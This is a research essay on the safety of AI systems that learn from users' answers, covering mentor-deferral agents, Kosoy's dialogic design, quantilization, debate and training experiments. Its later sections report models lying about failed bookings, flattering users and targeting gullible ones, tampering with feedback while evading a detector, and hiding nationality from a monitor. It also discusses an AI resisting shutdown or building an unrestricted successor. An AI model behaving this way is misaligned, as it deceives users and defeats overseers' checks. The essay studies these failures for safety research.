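*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives the agent a prior that allows for rewards as low as −*L*, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent maximises ordinary expected reward, and a mentor takes over whenever the best value it expects is −1 or less. If a hypothesis with probability *p* predicts −*L* forever, the expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*, which reaches −1 when *p* is 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 199, a 1% probability for that hypothesis is enough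 to bring in the mentor. In this design an altered prior does produce a confidence threshold, much as Kosoy suggested.

The prior covers every environment that a program could simulate, including some in which anything new leads to −*L*. If the shortest program that recognises an event takes *K* bits, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does, provided that

$$L\ge 2^{K+C}$$

for some constant *C*. If *L* is 1,000 times this minimum, the mentors must have caused the event 36 times before the agent can cause it. This makes the design more tolerant of an occasional slip than Cohen and Hutter's, where one precedent is enough.

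The required *L* depends on how simple the event is. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles *L*, which also doubles the limit on how often the agent may have to defer to a mentor for safety. A program that recognises manipulative questions would probably be long, so *L* would have to be enormous. The guarantee would need a smaller *L* for a simple rule that covers most such questions, such as a maximum question length, if the mentors always follow it.

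The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, to discover strategies it wouldn't try by itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, which means looking about ten steps ahead, mentors would still be in charge about 19% of the time around the millionth step and 3% around the billionth. With a factor of 0.99, they would be in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. It also plans as though no mentor will ever take over. They warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

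### How much help each design needs

| Design | What it guards against | Limit on requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | entering a trap | total grows as the fourth root of the horizon |
| Cohen and Hutter | being the first to cause an event | probability of asking falls to zero, at no stated rate |
| Cohen and colleagues | events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator | probability of asking falls to zero, with a finite sum of cubes |
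| Bengio and colleagues | actions with too high a chance of harm | none, because the guardrail refuses instead of asking |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | being the first to cause an event with a short description | about $T^{2/3}\log T$ exploratory steps out of *T*, plus a fixed number for safety |

Kosoy's proof allows only finitely many hypotheses, whereas the others allow an infinite list. All five assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Cohen and colleagues say this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but leave that to future work. For a question channel, the approximation would have to be accurate about the effects of manipulative questions. A model that predicted almost everything about the user but missed the effect of one such question would give the AI no reason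 to hesitate before asking it.

The designs with mentors also need a competent mentor to be available whenever the AI is unsure. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. An AI that learns by asking questions would often lose little by abstaining, since it could just not ask. But Plaut proves that if every situation is too far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would help, and its average regret per round never shrinks to zero. An algorithm that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret.

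## Limiting how the AI chooses its questions

An AI that abstains from every doubtful question avoids trouble but may never learn what its user wants. In Kosoy's 2019 design, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, the AI learns largely by asking questions. She said it was the alignment scheme she then found most promising. The design limits how hard the AI may search for a question and makes it argue against its own explanations.

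### A conversation in a formal language

The AI writes each question in a formal language that can describe its whole model of the world, including the user's rewards and corruption. The model also covers the question channel and the user's behaviour, so the AI can ask about the effects of its own questions. The answer to each question is a number, such as the probability that a formal statement is true. The booking assistant might ask for the probability that the user would prefer the train on more than half of next year's trips.

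Each question comes with a plain-language explanation, which Kosoy calls an annotation. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, and answers the question only if the annotation is accurate and they know the answer. The AI and the user build up a shared vocabulary. Once the user has accepted an explanation of "a tiring journey", the AI can use that phrase to explain more complicated ideas. This saves effort, but a mistake in an early explanation would carry over into every later one that relies on it.

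Kosoy tries to assume little about the user's competence. If two answers conflict, the AI explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. If the user changes their mind, the later answer counts. If the user declines to answer, the theorist must either assume that the remaining answers are enough or compare the AI with an ideal agent that knows only the answers it could have obtained. The AI can also predict an answer instead of asking.

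Some decisions can't wait for the user to finish thinking. Suppose the assistant could buy a non-refundable annual bus pass, and the offer ends on Friday. Shortly before the deadline, it asks for a committed answer and explains what the user would gain and give up with each possible reply. The user can still change that answer later. If the assistant has already bought the pass, it can't return it, but it then makes the best plan it can. Kosoy's later version replaces this mechanism with the user's own expectations about how their judgement will improve.

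Users can also ask questions. The AI translates them into the formal language, and the user checks the translation before the AI answers. A detailed, accurate answer about the future might manipulate the user, so Kosoy suggests either keeping answers short or shaping the prior so that the AI can recognise and withhold dangerous content.

One reader said that the design had many parts and might benefit from a proof that it solves a single formal problem. Kosoy replied that most of the parts reflect particular assumptions about the user, and she wasn't sure they would all reduce to something simple. But she does have a single criterion for success, a regret bound relative to what the user knows. This means that in the long run, the AI should do about as well as the best policy it could have followed given the user's knowledge, including what they know about their values.

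### What a proof has to assume about questions

A question that does permanent damage can keep a regret bound from shrinking towards zero. Suppose the AI needs to ask 100 questions to learn what it has to know, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misleading the user forever, after which the AI gets no reward. The chance that at least one question does this is about 1%, so the AI's regret can't fall below about 1% of the achievable reward, however far ahead it looks. To prove that regret vanishes, a theorist must assume that the risk is zero or show that the AI can make the total risk across all its questions as small as necessary.

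Kosoy reduced the problem to a small game. There is a set of actions *A*, a set of queries *Q* and a set of annotations *N*. The possible worlds are

$$W=[0,1]^A\times\{\text{good},\text{bad},\text{ugly}\}^{Q\times N}$$

A world assigns each action a reward between 0 and 1, and labels each pair of a query and an annotation as good, bad or ugly. Each query *q* has a fixed meaning σ(*q*), a quantity whose value depends on the world. The user has beliefs *h*\* about which world is real, and the AI has only a prior over what those beliefs might be. In each round, the AI either takes an action, which earns its reward and ends the game, or makes an annotated query.

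| Label of the annotated query | What happens |
|---|---|
| Good | The AI receives the user's expected value for σ(*q*) |
| Bad | The AI receives nothing, and the game continues |
| Ugly | The game ends with zero reward |

The aim is an algorithm that asks few questions and does nearly as well, judged by the user's beliefs, as it would have if it had known those beliefs from the start.

With its scores divided by 10, the booking assistant gives a 60% probability to a user who expects 1.0 from the bus and 0.4 from the train, and 40% to a user who expects 0.2 and 0.9. If it books without asking, it takes the bus and scores 0.68 on average. A good query about the train returns 0.4 or 0.9, so the assistant learns which user it has and then scores 0.96 on average. If the query is ugly with probability *p*, the average score from asking is 0.96(1 − *p*). This is better than not asking if *p* is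 below 29%, but the theorem requires more than that. To come within 0.01 of the ideal 0.96, the assistant needs a *p* of about 1% or less.

Sometimes no algorithm can come close. Suppose either of two queries would reveal the user's preference, but one is ugly and the assistant can't tell which. Trying either is worth 0.48, so the assistant should book the bus, which is worth 0.68. Proving that an algorithm can come close therefore requires an assumption that rules out such cases. For example, the formal language can describe the labels as well as the rewards, so a third query might safely ask the user which of the two is ugly, though this helps only if the user knows.

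Kosoy posed the game as a research problem, asking for bounds that some algorithm achieves and bounds that no algorithm can beat. She suggested starting with bounds that depend on the sizes of the sets, but gave no solution. Later work has solved related problems. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) gives algorithms whose regret approaches zero while their requests for help become increasingly rare. But asking for help is harmless in that setting, whereas a query in Kosoy's game can be catastrophic.

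### Drawing from the best ordinary questions

Kosoy's own defence is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015. The AI starts from a base distribution *D* of ordinary actions, for instance the questions a human interviewer might ask. It ranks them by how useful it expects them to be, then draws at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the best one. Each question in that fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *D*, and the rest become impossible. The chance of a manipulative question therefore rises by at most the same factor. If one ordinary question in a million is manipulative and the AI draws from the best 1%, then

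$$P(\text{manipulative})\le\frac{0.000001}{0.01}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

A quantilizer reaches this limit when the manipulative questions all rank near the top. If ten out of ten million ordinary questions are manipulative, those ten may well score highest for an AI that believes every reply. An AI that takes the best question will then pick one of them, while a quantilizer that chooses among the best 100,000 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. A better model of the user doesn't raise the limit, because the limit depends only on the base distribution and the fraction of questions the quantilizer chooses from.

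MIRI reports that Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those that keep this kind of harm low. Ryan Carey explains why in *When to Use Quantilization*. If a strategy makes one action much more likely than usual, that action might carry all of the hidden harm. Penalising unusual actions isn't enough to prevent this, because an agent that maximises its score minus a penalty still tends to settle on a single action.

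Carey adds that the guarantee covers only hidden harms. For example, an ordinary question might occasionally lead a user to notice a fault in the form, a benefit that the AI's score ignores. Drawing only from the top 1% might eliminate such questions. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

#### How rare the dangerous questions must be

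Kosoy's key assumption is that finding a useful question takes much less optimisation than finding a malicious one. The table shows what happens if one ordinary question in a million is manipulative and the AI draws only from the useful ones.

| Ordinary questions that are useful | Limit on the risk per question | Questions before the total limit reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
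| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

So manipulative questions must be much rarer than useful ones, and the gap must grow with the number of questions the AI needs. The first questions about travel may be easy to find, but a question that settles a subtle conflict between two values may take far more searching, which narrows the gap.

The assumption is false if "malicious" includes ordinary leading questions. If the base distribution comes from people's questions and nearly a third of those are leading, as they were for the psychologists in Järvilehto and colleagues' study, the best 1% could all be leading. The assumption is more plausible for questions that permanently change someone's values or break the software, because people rarely ask those by accident. Quantilization therefore defends against traps, but the AI still needs a sensible prior to discount milder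 steering.

The base distribution may also come from a model of people rather than from people themselves. Suppose the AI learns from 10,000 human questions, none of them manipulative. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives the next question a 1 in 10,002 chance of being manipulative. If the model asks manipulative questions at that rate, a question drawn from its best 1% has up to a 1% chance of being manipulative.

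Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a similar problem affects KL regularisation, which keeps a trained system's behaviour close to a base policy and does not reliably control an advanced agent if that policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. They fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, although models at the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, objects to quantilization on more practical grounds, arguing that designers would struggle to choose the right fraction and distribution.

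#### How hard to select

A simpler method, suggested in a comment under *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, is to sample *N* actions and take the best. If the AI samples 100 ordinary questions, the chance that any of them is manipulative is about 1 in 10,000, the same limit as before. The actual risk depends on how the manipulative questions score. If they score like the others, the chance that the AI picks one is 1 in a million.

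*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this dependence in systems that use one learned model to screen out unsafe candidates and another to score the rest. The outcome depends on how often the base policy produces unsafe candidates and how high the best of them score. An AI that learns by asking questions is close to the worst case if it believes every reply, because manipulative questions score highest when they succeed in steering the reply.

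Selecting harder can therefore lower the true reward, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows for language models that choose among sampled outputs. As selection gets harder, the true reward may keep rising, or it may rise to a threshold and then fall. Suppose one question in 100 is useful and gains 1 point, one in a million is manipulative and loses 1,000 points, and the rest are worth nothing. Suppose also that a manipulative question is always chosen if it is in the sample. The best of 100 questions is then worth about 0.53 points on average, the best of 230 about 0.67, and the best of 1,000 almost nothing. The paper shows that a designer can find the threshold efficiently when the true reward has a single peak. To do this for an AI's questions, though, the designer would have to measure the true reward, which requires knowing which answers were manipulated.

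### What happens over a thousand questions

If the risk is limited to 1 in 10,000 per question, the limit on the total risk reaches 10% after 1,000 questions. If the risks are independent and each is at its limit, the total is 9.5%. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Kosoy expects the AI to learn about corruption as it goes and stay further away from malicious questions. If this halved the risk per question after every 100 questions, the total would never exceed 2%. But the AI couldn't learn about corruption from the suspect answers alone.

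These figures include only questions that are harmful on their own, but a series of innocent questions can also manipulate someone. Each draw from the best 1% can make a question up to 100 times more likely, so three draws can make a particular series of three questions up to a million times more likely. A manipulative series that ordinary interviewers would produce once in a billion interviews could then occur once in a thousand.

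The AI could instead rank whole interviews of 1,000 questions and draw from the best 1% of those. If each ordinary question has a one in a million chance of being manipulative, an ordinary interview has about a 0.1% chance of containing a manipulative question, so the limit for the chosen interview is still 10%. But because the factor of 100 now applies to the whole interview, any manipulative series of questions is also at most 100 times as likely as in an ordinary interview. The search is much weaker, roughly equivalent to picking the best of 100 complete interviews instead of the best of 100 candidates for every question.

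Kosoy worked out a more flexible version for an agent that moves between states and knows how its actions affect them. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_0(s)}$$

Here $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state *s*, with later time counting for less, and $Z_0(s)$ is that share under an ordinary reference policy. The penalty depends on the state whose share grows by the largest factor, and η sets how cautious the agent is. If ordinary questioning leaves the user misled 0.1% of the time and the largest factor is 20, the AI's questioning can't leave the user misled more than 2% of the time. Kosoy proved that a computer can find such a policy in reasonable time, so this kind of quantilization isn't much harder than ordinary optimization.

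But the reference policy has to be safe over the whole period. If each ordinary question has a one in a million chance of misleading the user permanently, an agent that looks about 1,000 questions ahead counts the user as misled 0.1% of the time, and one that looks a million questions ahead, about half the time. Kosoy planned to extend the method to agents that have to learn how their environment works, by letting a human advisor supply the reference policy. She expected the regret bound to include a term proportional to how often that policy falls into traps. The proof would then assume that ordinary questions rarely do lasting damage, rather than that no question ever does.

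In 2021, Kosoy proposed another way to handle repeated selection. While working on a task, the user regularly estimates the chances of succeeding or failing over various periods if the AI gives no further help. Suppose the user puts the chance of failing in the next hour at 1%, and the user's estimates are well calibrated. The AI samples five ways the user might spend that hour and picks the one it expects to leave the user most hopeful about eventual success. This raises the chance of failure to at most 5%, so the AI takes over only if it can show that the expected benefit is larger than the added risk. Kosoy argued that this avoids the problem of repeated selection because the AI relies on the user to judge long-run prospects. But the user's forecasts are also answers, and they would mislead the AI if earlier questions had made the user overconfident.

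### Making the AI argue against its annotation

To guard against misleading annotations, Kosoy has the AI write a second text that tries to refute each one, as in a debate. Suppose the formal question asks whether cost outweighs time in every case, and the annotation reads "Do you like to save money?" In the rebuttal, the AI might point out that answering yes would also mean taking a nine-hour bus to save one dollar. The user can then reject the annotation.

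This works only if the flaw is easy to explain. Debate theorists have long worried about obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides an error so well that an equally capable opponent can't find it efficiently. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. An honest debater can win by breaking its claim into solvable parts, provided the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts don't overturn it. The judge rejects a true claim if every practical way of breaking it down is unstable. Mistakenly rejecting an annotation does little harm, because the AI can write another one.

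Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improve the guarantee. It now holds for every claim instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. One debater splits a claim into parts. The other either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts or picks one part to dispute further.

For example, the AI might test its annotation on 99 sample trips and claim that the plain and formal versions agree on 66 of them, when the rule requires them to agree on a majority. If they don't meet that rule, they agree on at most 49 trips, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim, and a few checks are usually enough. If the AI had claimed only 50 matches, a single false claim could decide the outcome, and the opponent could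 object that the argument is too fragile.

A majority is a low standard for a translation, though. If the plain and formal versions must agree on all 99 trips, one mismatch refutes the annotation, and a random check might find it only one time in 99. In the theory, an honest opponent catches a lie in a single run with a probability of at least $\rho^{-d}$, where *d* is the number of levels of argument and ρ is a sensitivity measure. ρ is 4 for a majority rule when two thirds of the parts support the claim, and 99 for the rule that all must match. At three levels, the minimum probability is 1 in 64 for the majority rule and about 1 in 970,000 for the strict one. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if verdicts are its only source of information about human judgement. Debate is therefore least efficient for claims like an annotation that must be exactly right.

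The judge may not need to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, a judge can decide the debate by inspecting at most about log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

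These results protect a judge who can't check everything, but in Kosoy's problem the arguments may also change the judge. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theory treats human judgement as a fixed oracle. Their own theory does too, but a user whose verdict changes after a long and skilful argument isn't a fixed oracle. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

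### Doing no worse than a safe default

Kosoy's dangerousness measure compares running the AI until some event *S* with following a safe default until then, and in both cases the best possible policy takes over at *S*. This handover can greatly reduce the risk the AI is allowed to take. Suppose the booking assistant's default is never to ask, which earns 6.8 points a week, compared with 8.6 for asking. If nobody ever replaced the assistant, it could accept a risk *p* of up to 21% that asking permanently corrupts the user. If a perfect assistant, which earns 9.6 points a week, will take over after one year of a 1,000-week period, a corrupted user would lose that benefit too, so the limit on *p* falls to just under 1%. If the perfect assistant will arrive after a single week, the limit is about 0.02%. Without *S*, an AI could satisfy the requirement while destroying opportunities that only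 a better successor could use.

Kosoy also applies the measure to an attempt to shut the AI down. Suppose the user's stated beliefs support the shutdown. An AI that does something irreversible to the user to prevent the shutdown would score as highly dangerous, because the loss is permanent. One that delays the shutdown for a long time would also score as dangerous, because the reward lost in the meantime adds up. An AI with low dangerousness would at most resist briefly and harmlessly, then comply.

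She thinks low dangerousness might be achievable because the AI can test its predictions of the user without a good prior. If it draws 300 questions at random from a fixed distribution and predicts every answer correctly, it can be about 95% confident that it would be wrong on fewer than 1% of questions from that distribution. It could take only the actions that such tests show to be safe and otherwise follow the default. Designers could let an algorithm they don't understand suggest actions, as long as it supplied a formal certificate of safety for each one and a simple, trusted program checked the certificates.

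The same reasoning explains why Kosoy thinks the requirement may be infeasible if the design needs debate. The 300 tests show how the user answers after reading particular annotations and rebuttals, but they don't rule out that a different rebuttal would change the answer. The newer debate theorems don't remove this difficulty, since they assume a judge whose verdicts are already fixed.

Ebtekar and Cohen designed an agent that has both a safety guarantee and regret that grows more slowly than time. Kosoy also wants a safety requirement and a regret bound to hold together, so this result is encouraging. But the truth must be among their agent's hypotheses, whereas Kosoy wants low dangerousness to hold even when the user's beliefs are too complex for any of the AI's hypotheses to describe.

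## What happens when models are trained on users' responses

Most of the learners described so far exist only in proofs and small simulations, but AI companies already train language models on people's responses. To match the theory exactly, a system would have to write its own questions, infer its goal from the replies, and be scored on how well it achieves that goal. No published experiment on a language model seems to have all three features, so nearly all the evidence is indirect. In most studies, people rate work the model has already finished, while in others an overseer approves or disapproves of each step during a task. Researchers have also trained models to write questions, but they usually score those models against an answer they already know.

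### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

The standard way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's judgements and then scores the model's answers during further training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing.

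In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Wen and colleagues paid the evaluators more for correct verdicts and compared the models before and after RLHF on 250 problems per task.

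| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

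The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests without solving the whole problem.

During training, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and no person rated its programs. These tests stood in for human evaluators, because evaluators in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. Learning to pass them was enough for the model to mislead real evaluators. However, the evaluators had little time and might have caught more errors with more. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

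This resembles the learner that treats every answer as true, because training counts an approval equally whether the evaluator understood the output or was misled by it. But the question is always the same ("Is this correct?"), so the model can influence the answer only by changing the work being evaluated.

### Picking out the users who can be gamed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a model that had information about the person rating it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, the users rated its replies, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

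The experiments covered four settings: a therapy chatbot, a booking assistant, advice about risky behaviour, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views.

The booking assistant used a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave low ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Training produced this leading question without anyone writing it. This differs somewhat from the case in the theory, because the reward came from the user's rating and the assistant wasn't using the reply to infer what the user wanted.

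At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could game. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, so they made only some of the therapy users gameable. These users had backgrounds implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else.

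A group as small as 2% of users is enough because the model can tell them apart from the rest and treat them differently. If it encouraged everyone's worst impulses, it would lose good ratings from the other 98%. By encouraging only the 2%, it can keep those ratings and gain more. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't say that the gameable users were gullible.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the model's scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different from those of the original model. Mixing safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings. However, the assistant learned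 to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

Williams and colleagues built the gameable users themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find such people, but not how many there are. They also admit that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users had good experiences after taking harmful advice. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two, so the experiment is weak evidence about slow persuasion over months.

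### A flattering update

A few months later, something similar happened with real users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

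The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

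OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The company tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences between replies and use of the product. Those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. If training on users' ratings makes a model more flattering, that model will tend to pass a check based on the same kind of ratings.

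OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people later regret. But a model rewarded for satisfying users months later would also be rewarded for changing what satisfies them, and it would have more time to do so.

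### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, had already worked on a remedy for an assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. They worried that it might change the user's preferences so that they were easier to satisfy. In their method, an action can't earn credit from the feedback it has tampered with:

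1. The agent draws an action at random from its current policy and takes it.
2. It draws a second action, the query, independently from the same policy.
3. It asks the supervisor how good the query would be as an action.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to the reply. The action the agent actually took gets no credit.

Suppose an assistant can either book a trip or tamper with the feedback form so that it adds 10 to every score. The user would give booking a 1 and tampering a 0, and the assistant currently does each half the time. If the assistant asks about the action it has just taken, tampering scores 10 and booking scores 1, so training favours tampering. If it chooses which action to ask about independently of what it did, the form adds an average of 5 to either score. Booking then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours booking.

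The update to the policy's parameters θ, with a learning rate of α, is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *k* is the query, δ is the supervisor's true approval, and $c_{s'}$ is the corruption in the state the agent's action led to. Because *k* is independent of that action, the corruption term averages to zero, so the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted feedback.

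Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Feedback reached each agent through the positions of movable blocks, so an agent could change its own score by pushing a block. The researchers compared Q-learning with policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly, as in the formula. They counted an episode as tampering if the score was ever off by more than 10.

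| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
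| Trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradients, decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. This is discouraging for any defence that trains the AI against a learned detector of invalid answers.

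The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, so it was more reliable than a person would be. The proof also assumes that tampering raises or lowers the score of every query by the same amount. That would be true if the user started rating everything more generously, but not if the user only came to like night buses. Suppose the user approves of the train at 1 and the bus at 0, and the assistant spends half its turns praising buses, which temporarily adds 10 to the user's score for the bus. Queries about the bus then average 5 and queries about the train still score 1, so the assistant learns to book the bus.

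Decoupling protects the answer from what the agent does elsewhere, but it also leaves the answer open to corruption by a leading question. In these experiments, the agent had no wording to choose because each query was just an action for the supervisor to score.

### Approving a step without waiting for its results

Most of the drop in tampering came before decoupling was introduced. The approval agents tampered far less than the standard one because training scored each action only by its immediate approval. They pushed a block if they came across one while collecting apples, but didn't go out of their way to create opportunities to tamper.

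*MONA* builds on this idea; its name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA drops the sum and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action seems for the rest of the task:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

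The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is worth taking. Later outcomes don't affect the reward for earlier steps.

For example, suppose the booking assistant can open with a leading question or a plain one. With these invented scores, the two methods reward different questions:

| Opening question | Overseer's approval | Score from the booking that follows | Credit in ordinary training | Credit with MONA |
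|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

If the overseer couldn't tell that the first question was leading and gave both questions an approval of 0.5, ordinary training would favour the leading question even more strongly, while MONA would give them equal credit.

In the most relevant of the paper's three experiments, a model turned a plain-English request into test cases and then wrote a program. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, then wrote programs that passed them and failed a better set of tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the better ones. This comes close to cake or death because the model with ordinary training chose a goal that was easy to meet, although no person answered a question. The researchers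 had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment doesn't show how often a normal model would do this.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed an applicant from Welsh to English, the model described the same finances more doubtfully. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality. In the third experiment, a small grid world, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera to score twice for the same job, and the MONA agent didn't.

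The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task after each summary, and approval depended on how good its decision was. The model again learned to hint at nationality. When an AI asks users questions, the overseer therefore has to judge each question before seeing how the conversation turns out. Basing approval on the user's satisfaction at the end would restore the incentive to steer.

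MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to manipulate whoever gives the approval, and it doesn't prevent flattery in a single reply. A leading question that impresses the overseer would still earn a high score. The method may reduce performance as well, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand.

### Questions the model writes itself

Several recent projects train language models to ask clarifying questions, which brings them closer to value learning. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a model for questions that helped it identify a simulated customer's goal. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

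$$R=\log P(G^*\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G^*\mid x)$$

where *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* and *A* are the question and answer, and *G*\* is the customer's true goal, which the researchers know. In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking how they wanted to pay earned 0.65 because it brought out a missing gift card number. Asking them to confirm the size and colour they had already given earned −0.05.

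This reward discourages leading questions as long as the true goal is fixed. The booking assistant thought there was a 40% chance that the user cared about time. Its honest question would receive a reward of about 0.26 on average. A leading question that always got a yes would receive about −0.27 if the assistant believed the answer, because 60% of users would really care about money and the yes would move the assistant away from the truth. The true goal is an uninfluenceable target in Armstrong's sense, and Deng and colleagues state in their derivation that they assume the user's intent is fixed before the question. With real users, there is no record of the true goal to check against, so a designer would have to replace *G*\* with something the model might be able to influence.

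Even with the answer key, the model soon learned to ask little except vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" This worked because the first simulated customer was very cooperative and responded to such questions by revealing the next part of its goal. Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter simulated customer that answered vague questions with replies like "No, that's all." The trained questioner then raised the success rate on shopping and airline tasks from 15.4% to 17.8%, and a larger version reached 19.4%.

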